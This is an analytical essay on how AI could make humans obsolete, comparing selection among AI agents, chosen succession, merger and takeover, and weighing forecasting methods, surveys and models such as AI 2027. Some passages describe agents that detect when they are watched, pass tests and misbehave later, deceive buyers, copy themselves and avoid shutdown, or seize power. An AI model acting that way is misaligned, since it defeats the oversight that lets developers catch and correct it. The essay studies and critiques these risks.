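Let $z$ be 1 for an agent that breaks the law whenever it can get away with it, and 0 for an agent that never does. Let $w$ be the number of copies firms make of an agent each round. The left side is the change in the share of lawbreaking agents. The first term on the right is the effect of copying some agents more than others, and the second is the effect of differences between an agent and its copies, such as those caused by retraining.

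Suppose 10 agents out of 100 are lawbreakers. In each round, firms replace each law-abiding agent with one copy and each lawbreaker with 1.2 copies on average, because lawbreakers earn more. After one round, 12 agents out of 102 are lawbreakers, or 11.8 per cent. They make up about half the population after 12 rounds and about 90 per cent after 24. But if developers catch and retrain 15 per cent of the lawbreaking copies in every round, the share stays at 10 per cent. If they catch more than one in six, the lawbreakers eventually disappear.

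These numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on how fast people correct bad traits compared with how fast competition rewards them. In an appendix, Hendrycks defines the resemblance condition more precisely as retention "without developmental bias". Retraining that consistently pushes agents towards obeying the law is such a bias. He has good reasons to expect that there will be too little of it. An agent that can detect when people are watching may pass their tests and misbehave later, a careless company may skip the retraining, and people may depend on an agent too heavily to withdraw it.

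People also choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which cows to breed. Hendrycks replies that people seldom make these choices freely. A manager may buy the most profitable agent because her firm would otherwise go bankrupt, so Hendrycks treats nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. His argument is convincing when an agent benefits its buyer at other people's expense, for example by evading pollution rules. It is less convincing when the agent harms its buyer, since no manager wants an agent that deceives her. Web browsers, another of Hendrycks's examples, evolved to serve their users better, and people abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and unsafe. But users could see when a browser was slow, and they may find it much harder to tell a useful agent from one that only appears useful.

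His use of the word "selfish" also makes the conclusion sound more alarming than it is. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whatever it intends, so software that puts a clerk out of work counts as selfish. It is hard to deny that markets favour AI that is selfish in this sense, but much of it could spread without endangering anyone's life.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, whereas even developers don't fully understand how today's language models work. This shows that people will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems act against people.

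The argument that AI systems with harmful traits could replace humanity relies on an analogy with gorillas. Most people don't want to harm gorillas, but gorillas are at risk of extinction because humans use the land they need. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, describes AI systems becoming embedded in society and irreversibly expanding their influence, leaving people with less. For people to die out as well, AI systems would have to compete with them for food, land or energy and leave them too little to survive. Hendrycks thinks careful design, regulation and cooperation between countries could weaken the competition enough to prevent this.

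### Chosen succession

When Moravec compares intelligent machines to children, he predicts that they will take over from us and judges that we should be glad. Someone can accept the prediction but hate the prospect, or hope for such successors but doubt that anyone will ever build them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession by digital intelligence or enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no common government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

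The lack of a common government matters less than Sutton suggests. In 1987, countries that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out chemicals destroying the ozone layer. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be harder, because countries could gain far more by breaking it, but it wouldn't require them to agree about anything else. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power, since brilliant physicists take orders from ordinary politicians. Sutton could fairly answer that superintelligence would differ from us more than physicists differ from politicians.

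None of this shows that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, but some people think it would be, or at least that it would be acceptable. Hendrycks collects several of their statements. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber finds it "okay" that humans won't remain the crown of creation, because he sees them as part of a grander movement from lower to higher complexity. In the physicist Max Tegmark's account of an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, Page believes that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

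Hendrycks objects that these thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals because this lets them have more cubs of their own. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. Evolution among AI systems could likewise produce endless conflict, which would be bad for the AI systems too. He also argues that even someone who cares only about filling the universe with intelligent life has little reason to hurry. He estimates that slowing AI development would at worst mean the loss of a few colonised galaxies a year, while a mistake could lose the entire future.

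The successors also may not be conscious. If they were not, they could fill the galaxy with laboratories and nobody would enjoy the discoveries. *AI 2027* ends with a similar scenario, in which AI systems build a flourishing research civilisation that no human lives to see. Defenders of succession can reply that if the successors were conscious and lived well, preferring humans would be mere loyalty to our own species. This is a serious reply, but it would justify replacement only by successors of that kind, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

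A company that built humanity's successors would also be choosing for billions of people who had not agreed to it. Parents, by contrast, make their own choice to have children and usually hope to live alongside them for decades.

Merger through enhancement avoids part of this problem, because each person could decide for herself. In Moravec's version, a surgeon gradually replaces the brain with a simulation. Merger can be a lasting alternative to replacement only if the procedure works, enough people want it, and those who undergo it can keep up with pure machines. The last requirement may be the hardest. Hendrycks estimates that computer hardware runs at least a million times faster than neurons, so for every second a person spent thinking, a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days. Anyone who kept part of her biological brain would be at a disadvantage, and competition would push her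 to replace it.

Whether the patient would survive the operation is a philosophical question. If the surgeon could run the simulation without destroying the original brain, there would be two of her, and the one on the operating table would probably not agree to die just because the other was doing well. Moravec's gradual method makes this problem harder to notice but may not remove it. People who refused the surgery would also have to live among those who had accepted it, and might have as little influence as if machines had taken over.

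### What podcast guests argue

Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined how people argue about these futures in public. They used three language models to extract arguments from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews that often cover AI. Two of the models worked separately, and the third combined their results. The researchers split each argument into premises, including unstated ones. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

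Seven chains of reasoning, from six speakers, ended with AI making humans obsolete and becoming the successor species. The researchers summarise them in four steps. First, AI reaches or exceeds human ability across broad domains. Second, humans no longer have a unique, necessary role and become a biological bottleneck. Third, AI systems can copy themselves and operate independently, or are the next stage of development. Fourth, they take over the dominant role on Earth, leaving humans marginalised or obsolete.

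The weakest part of the argument is the phrase about the next stage of development. Someone could test whether AI systems can copy themselves and run without people, but calling them the next stage assumes the succession that the argument is supposed to establish. Having no necessary role also doesn't entail losing power, as the case of pensioners shows. To connect the two, a speaker would need something like the gradual disempowerment argument or a takeover. Even a marginalised species can survive for a very long time, so the argument would need a further reason for people to die before it could conclude that humans will go extinct.

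Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether the arguments are sound, and seven chains from one podcast are weak evidence of how common the view is elsewhere. Their comparison of opposing arguments is more informative. In debates on existential risk, claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the basic points of disagreement, forecasts 26 per cent and value judgements only 11 per cent. Most of these speakers presumably don't want humanity to end, but they disagree about whether AI will end it.

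In four chains of argument that the researchers class as optimistic, speakers say machines can carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans die. In two classed as pessimistic, speakers give nearly the same reasons for saying that machines will outlast fragile humans. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the speakers make similar predictions but differ over whether the outcome would be a legacy or a loss.

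### The main scenarios compared

In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment hypothesis writes that extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI system, or more gradually. Few authors name a first sign to look for, so the signs in the last column of the table are inferred from the cause each scenario describes.

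| Scenario | Cause | Speed | What people lose | Can they reverse it? | What they would see first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage collapse | Machines do every task more cheaply | Years to decades, perhaps with a sudden fall at the end | Economic role | Income support could replace wages; restoring wages would mean restricting machines | Pay falls across many occupations while output grows |
| Economy of brain emulations | Firms copy skilled minds at little cost | A few years once emulation is cheap | Economic role and most influence | Possibly, if governments limit copying early | A working emulation of a simple brain |
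| Control by a small elite | A few owners no longer need other people's labour | Years to decades | Influence, for everyone else | Only while the elite still depends on others | A few owners control the machines that do essential work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop depending on people | Years to decades | Influence | Easily at first, then less and less | Officials try to take decisions back from AI and fail |
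| Takeover | AI systems with their own aims seize power | Months to a few years | Influence, then possibly life | Not after the takeover succeeds | Developers catch a system deceiving them |
| Competition between AI systems | Firms and states copy the agents that win | Years to decades | Influence, then possibly the resources they need to live | While correction keeps pace with selection | Harmful traits return after retraining because they pay |
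| Chosen succession | People hand power to successors they admire | Unclear; perhaps generations | Their place as the beings that shape the future | Only if the successors agree | Laws let AI systems own property or hold office |
| Merger | People replace parts of their bodies and brains | Probably generations | Biological humanity, and perhaps personal survival | Not for someone whose brain is gone | Healthy people buy implants to compete at work |

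## How do forecasters arrive at dates and probabilities?

Most forecasting methods estimate when machines will have some capability, such as doing every job better and more cheaply than a person, but not what would then happen to people. Few estimate when people will become obsolete.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review these methods for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably affects society. The gaps can be long. American manufacturing became noticeably more productive only two to four decades after it began adopting electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by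 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Neither forecast covers whether people would still have a say in how they are governed.

### Asking researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The researchers wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered nearly all of them $50 to take part. About 15 per cent (2,778 people) replied.

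For each milestone, each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. RAND's review calls this year the median estimate, but it isn't the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three respondents put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 70, 50 and 0 per cent. The middle respondent's date is 2040, but the average chance by then is 40 per cent, so the group's date is later.

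The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. The group's combined forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

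Sarma and his co-authors write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The questionnaire contradicts this, because its instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Elsewhere, RAND's review defines HLMI as doing most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard from a different survey. Sarma and his colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of their draft and that human reviewers corrected conflated concepts, so the reviewers may have missed these two errors. Some respondents may still have understood the question as Sarma and his colleagues did, which Grace and her co-authors also consider possible.

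The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category for that last job was computer and mathematical work, which includes the respondents' own. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

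The form of the HLMI question also had a large effect on the answers. Half the participants gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, and their combined answers reached a 50 per cent chance in 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined answers reached 50 per cent in 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two results, 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts.

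Comparing survey rounds avoids some of this trouble because the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have convinced researchers that the remaining tasks would follow sooner. Or researchers may have so little to base the distant dates on that a modest change of mood shifts their estimates by decades. The framing effects make the second explanation at least as plausible.

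AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the new dates.

| Survey taken | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

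Only 10 per cent of those invited replied this time, and the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. That could matter a good deal. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive AI growth than the company researchers. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, but they also have money and reputations that depend on rapid progress.

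The survey question closest to obsolescence was about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent when the question mentioned future AI advances in general, and 10 per cent when it mentioned people's inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

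By December 2024 the median answer to the general version had also risen to 10 per cent, with an average of 18.3 per cent. The average is higher because a sizeable minority gave high numbers. Across all versions, about a quarter of respondents gave 25 per cent or more. Every version combines replacement with permanent loss of influence, so a researcher who expects people to live comfortably without any say could give the same answer as one who expects them to be dead.

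Elon University's *Being Human in 2035*, a canvass published in April 2025, asked more directly about what people might lose, including their agency and sense of purpose. About 300 technologists, academics and other commentators responded to the university's invitation, and 61 per cent expected deep or revolutionary change. This percentage describes only the people who answered, because they are not a random sample of any group. AI Impacts also hears from a minority of those it contacts, but it starts from a defined list and can check whether those who reply differ from those who don't. The canvass's essays are more useful than its percentage, since an argument can be good even if its author is unrepresentative.

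### Panels and tournaments

Forecasting panels and tournaments ask participants for reasons as well as numbers, and usually let them revise their answers. Many recruit superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

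IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a forecasting tournament's estimate of an about 3 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. That was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 per cent, and the two groups still disagreed substantially when the tournament ended.

People also find it hard to put numbers on very small chances. Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely may write 1 per cent because it feels like a small number. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who saw examples of other unlikely events gave much lower numbers.

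To find out why the disagreement persisted, FRI brought together 22 people for a further study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group, all specialists, gave a median 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Participants read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

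Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. If the groups had mainly disagreed about the next few years, the answer should have narrowed it much more.

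The groups were far closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years, giving median chances of 30 per cent (sceptics) and 40 per cent (worriers). Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. This matters for obsolescence, because a sceptic who gives a tiny chance of catastrophe by 2100 may think a bad outcome fairly likely later. But FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the study is weak evidence of how most experts differ.

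Definitions can make two estimates look further apart than they are. IDM mainly reports on an MIT study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates look far more pessimistic than 3 per cent by 2100 partly because the study counts losses of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe. A financial crash caused by AI could meet that definition without making humans obsolete.

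The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the April and May 2026 round, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

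The condition is easy to miss, but it means these experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), so they did not think it more likely than not. This is only a rough figure because it multiplies two medians. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an earlier date for HLMI, although HLMI also includes physical work and so should be harder to reach.

On narrower questions, superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. FRI asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave even odds of this happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. But in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of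 progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

Reports of a panel's answers can also mislead. In *Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress has been "rapid". FRI first presented this figure as an ordinary probability, then corrected it after the blogger titotal and others objected. An expert could answer 23 per cent because she was sure that this share of the panel would say so, or because she saw a 23 per cent chance that all of them would.

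Crowd forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting sites need a definition that somebody can check, which tends to make the target easier to reach and the date earlier. Sarma and his co-authors think the shift is stronger evidence because surveys, crowds and models have all moved in the same direction. That is reasonable, but these methods are less independent than they look, because the people answering surveys, betting on markets and choosing a model's inputs all follow the same product launches and read each other's forecasts.

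### Extending a trend

Moravec based his dates on hardware. In *Mind Children* he estimated the computing power needed to imitate the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion calculations per second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain by about 2030.

The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Restrepo cites estimates of up to $10^{18}$ operations per second, 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Closing that gap takes almost 17 doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the date moves back about 25 years. Like Joy's projection, Moravec's covers only the hardware.

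The best-known trend today is in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, however long the agent itself takes.

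If $h_0$ is the horizon today and $d$ is the time it takes to double, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Sarma and colleagues report a horizon of nearly five hours in METR's December 2025 evaluation, and a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth recently. Going from five hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes 8.6 doublings, which would take until about the end of 2030 at seven months per doubling, or until late 2028 at four. By May 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, about the longest its current tasks can reliably measure.

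The horizon also depends on how reliable the AI must be. When FRI began its spring 2026 survey, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was only 1.5 hours. Many employers would want a much higher success rate, at least for work that nobody checks.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do, and had experienced workers judge the output. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI's success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. They found steady improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

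This is still some way from doing people's jobs, because the standard is work of "minimally sufficient quality" and the study covers only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do. Errors also add up. If a job takes ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of success, all ten will go right only about 60 per cent of the time. A worker who can spot and fix the mistakes could stay valuable for years.

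To get from any of these curves to loss of economic role, a forecaster has to assume that:

- the trend continues beyond the range where anyone has measured it;
- tasks with clear instructions and scoring represent whole jobs;
- machines also become reliable enough, cheap enough and able to do physical work;
- employers adopt them, and people find no other work that pays a living wage.

Loss of influence and replacement need further premises, and no measurement of task length tests those.

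### Building the assumptions into a model

Explicit models combine trends with estimates of things nobody has measured. A critic can change one of these estimates and see how far the date moves. In an influential 2020 model, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power needed to train AI with estimates based on the brain. Her median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that later analyses using newer data give dates around 2030, and that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the date by decades.

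Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch built the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. It estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the work of its best programmers faster and at low cost. One version extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough. The other estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for each remaining difference between the tests and real work. Both allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The forecasters ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a spread of dates.

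A forecaster's range of possible dates usually extends further after the most likely date than before it, because the event can't happen before today but could take decades.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031–2040 | 28% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely single year is 2027, though she still thinks there is an 82 per cent chance that the event won't happen that year. The running total of her probabilities doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030, so 2030 is her median.

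Models often produce this shape because they multiply uncertain quantities together. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for such products, then

$$t_{\text{most likely}} = t_{\text{median}} \times e^{-\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty. With a median wait of five years and $\sigma = 0.8$, the most likely wait is only 2.6 years. Greater uncertainty moves the most likely date closer to the present even if the median stays the same. A story set in the most likely year can therefore sound more urgent as its authors become less sure.

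In June 2025 titotal, who works as a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. His most important objection concerned a version of the time-horizon trend in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave this about as much weight as ordinary exponential growth. If the first doubling takes time $D$, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

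$$D + 0.9D + 0.9^2D + \dots = \frac{D}{1-0.9} = 10D$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1,024 hours, which is ten doublings from one hour. The table also shows a system that starts with a horizon of about 3.5 seconds, 1,024 times shorter than one hour.

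| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 months | 39 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 120 months | 53 months |

In the accelerating version, starting a thousand times further back delays the predicted date by only about 14 months. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed acceleration, and titotal argued that the forecasters had too little evidence for it. Several curves fit METR's few data points about equally well but lead to very different dates. He also found places where the published description didn't match the computer code. He offered no date of his own and thought people shouldn't base major life decisions on such a model.

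Lifland accepted and corrected several of the errors, but defended the acceleration. He reasoned that a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings should require fewer new skills than earlier ones. An AI system that could do everything people can would also have no upper limit on its horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point before then. This is a good argument that growth will speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10 per cent is the right rate, and the date depends on both.

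Lifland also argued that people have to plan around some estimate, and that a flawed model can be better than an unexamined hunch. titotal replied to this kind of argument that a complicated model can make a hunch look more rigorous than it is. Both points are fair. Publishing the model let titotal find the weak assumption, but most people who saw the headline date never looked at the equations.

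The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Forecasters still disagree about the shape of the curve, and their record for 2025 doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

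The new AI Futures model's forecasts can still shift a lot when one input changes. One such input is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on this skill and found that the best system's score had doubled every three months since December 2025. Putting that trend into the model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, and raised its estimate of the chance that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress from 51 to 88 per cent. The researchers call the substitution naive, partly because they chose tasks with quick, easily checked results, whereas research in an AI company often takes much longer to show whether an experiment was a good idea.

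## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Every method for predicting when powerful AI will arrive assumes that people can foresee, at least roughly, what researchers will achieve. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this is impossible, which would mean that forecasters who got the distant future right were lucky.

### Popper's proof

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can and should predict where history is heading. According to *Revisiting Popper* (2009), he observed that those who held it had been greatly impressed by how well astronomers could forecast the positions of the planets. But planets repeat the same movements and hardly anything disturbs them, whereas people keep learning new things.

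1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, no theory of history can do what theories in physics do.

The first premise is hard to dispute here, since nearly every scenario of human obsolescence begins with an invention. According to Mises Wire, Popper supports the second premise by arguing that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. For example, a physicist who predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would have had the theory then.

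Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that somebody will make one. A doctor in 1950 could reasonably expect a polio vaccine before long without knowing how to make it. Similarly, Korinek and Suh's argument that wages collapse once machines can do every task doesn't depend on how the machines work. Popper's argument is a stronger objection to forecasts about whether researchers will learn to make AI systems loyal, because the answer depends on methods that nobody has thought of yet.

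Some facts about the future also hold no matter what people discover. There cannot be more 40-year-olds in 2060 than there are six-year-olds now. Popper accepted part of this. He said his proof applied only to developments that new knowledge might influence, and that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

Climate is only partly predictable. The temperature in 2100 depends in part on energy technology that nobody has invented, but scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani defends Popper against a similar reply from the researcher Max Daniel. Daniel thought that astronomy and climatology had shown that some long-run prediction was possible, which left open whether people could make the particular predictions they need for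 planning.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, took a similar position in a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. In the abstract of *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021), he says Popper's critique overshoots its goal and asks in what sense people can study long-range futures falsifiably, that is, by making claims that evidence could refute. Popper used falsifiability to judge whether a theory is scientific, so a falsifiable forecast would meet that standard.

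Popper's proof is also about what can be known, and a forecaster who gives an event a 20 per cent chance doesn't claim to know whether it will happen. She only has to be more accurate than someone who guesses. The only way to find out whether people manage that over decades is to check old forecasts.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser tried to assess the accuracy of past long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own predictions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he reports that he could learn very little from forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

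Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Whether it came true depends on what "high-IQ" means. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but no machine could hold down an office job by 2000.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their accuracy. A forecaster whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50 per cent confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 per cent confident.

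Even a precise forecast is hard to judge without a baseline, meaning the score a simple rule would have achieved. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was about 3 per cent too high. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecaster overestimated the rise by about a quarter, and a forecast of no change would have been only 12 per cent too low.

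Forecasters had little reason to try hard, either. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. He paid for a new study of old forecasts, but that study had its own problems, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen.

These complaints apply to most of the classic texts on human obsolescence. Butler gave no date, and Joy didn't say how probable his outcome was. I. J. Good did better than most when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century, because a reader in 2001 could tell that this hadn't happened.

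### Judgements that took 25 years to score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' political forecasts. He wrote in 2015 that their accuracy had fallen towards chance on forecasts five years out, according to the notes Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's review. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller drop than he had expected. At that point, hardly any of Tetlock's longer-range forecasts had come due.

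*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, they also estimated the chance that borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

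The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - x)^2$$

Here $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who always gives 50 per cent scores 0.25.

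On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores averaged 0.034 and other participants' averaged 0.057. A forecaster who gave every country a zero chance would have scored about 0.08, because India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. When specialists put a country's chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so they weren't simply more alarmed than everyone else.

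On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. Both groups did better than someone who knew only how often borders would change, but as they forecast further ahead, their accuracy declined about two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons.

A likely reason is that building a bomb takes years of work at large facilities, and someone who understands centrifuges can judge how far a country has got. Borders, by contrast, can change because a president decides to invade. If that is right, the number of data centres in 2035 should be easier to forecast than what parliaments will do about them.

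The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including 4 nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. They spent roughly a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per cent of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. Warnings about nuclear weapons may also have helped to stop some countries from building them, which would make a sound warning look like a mistake.

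The study also tested whether people understand how risk builds up. If the chance of an event in each period is $f$, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A 10 per cent chance every five years becomes 41 per cent over 25 years. Most participants who started at 10 per cent or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this. Anyone who gives AI a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035, and 6 per cent by 2100, has either made the same mistake or believes that the danger nearly disappears after 2035.

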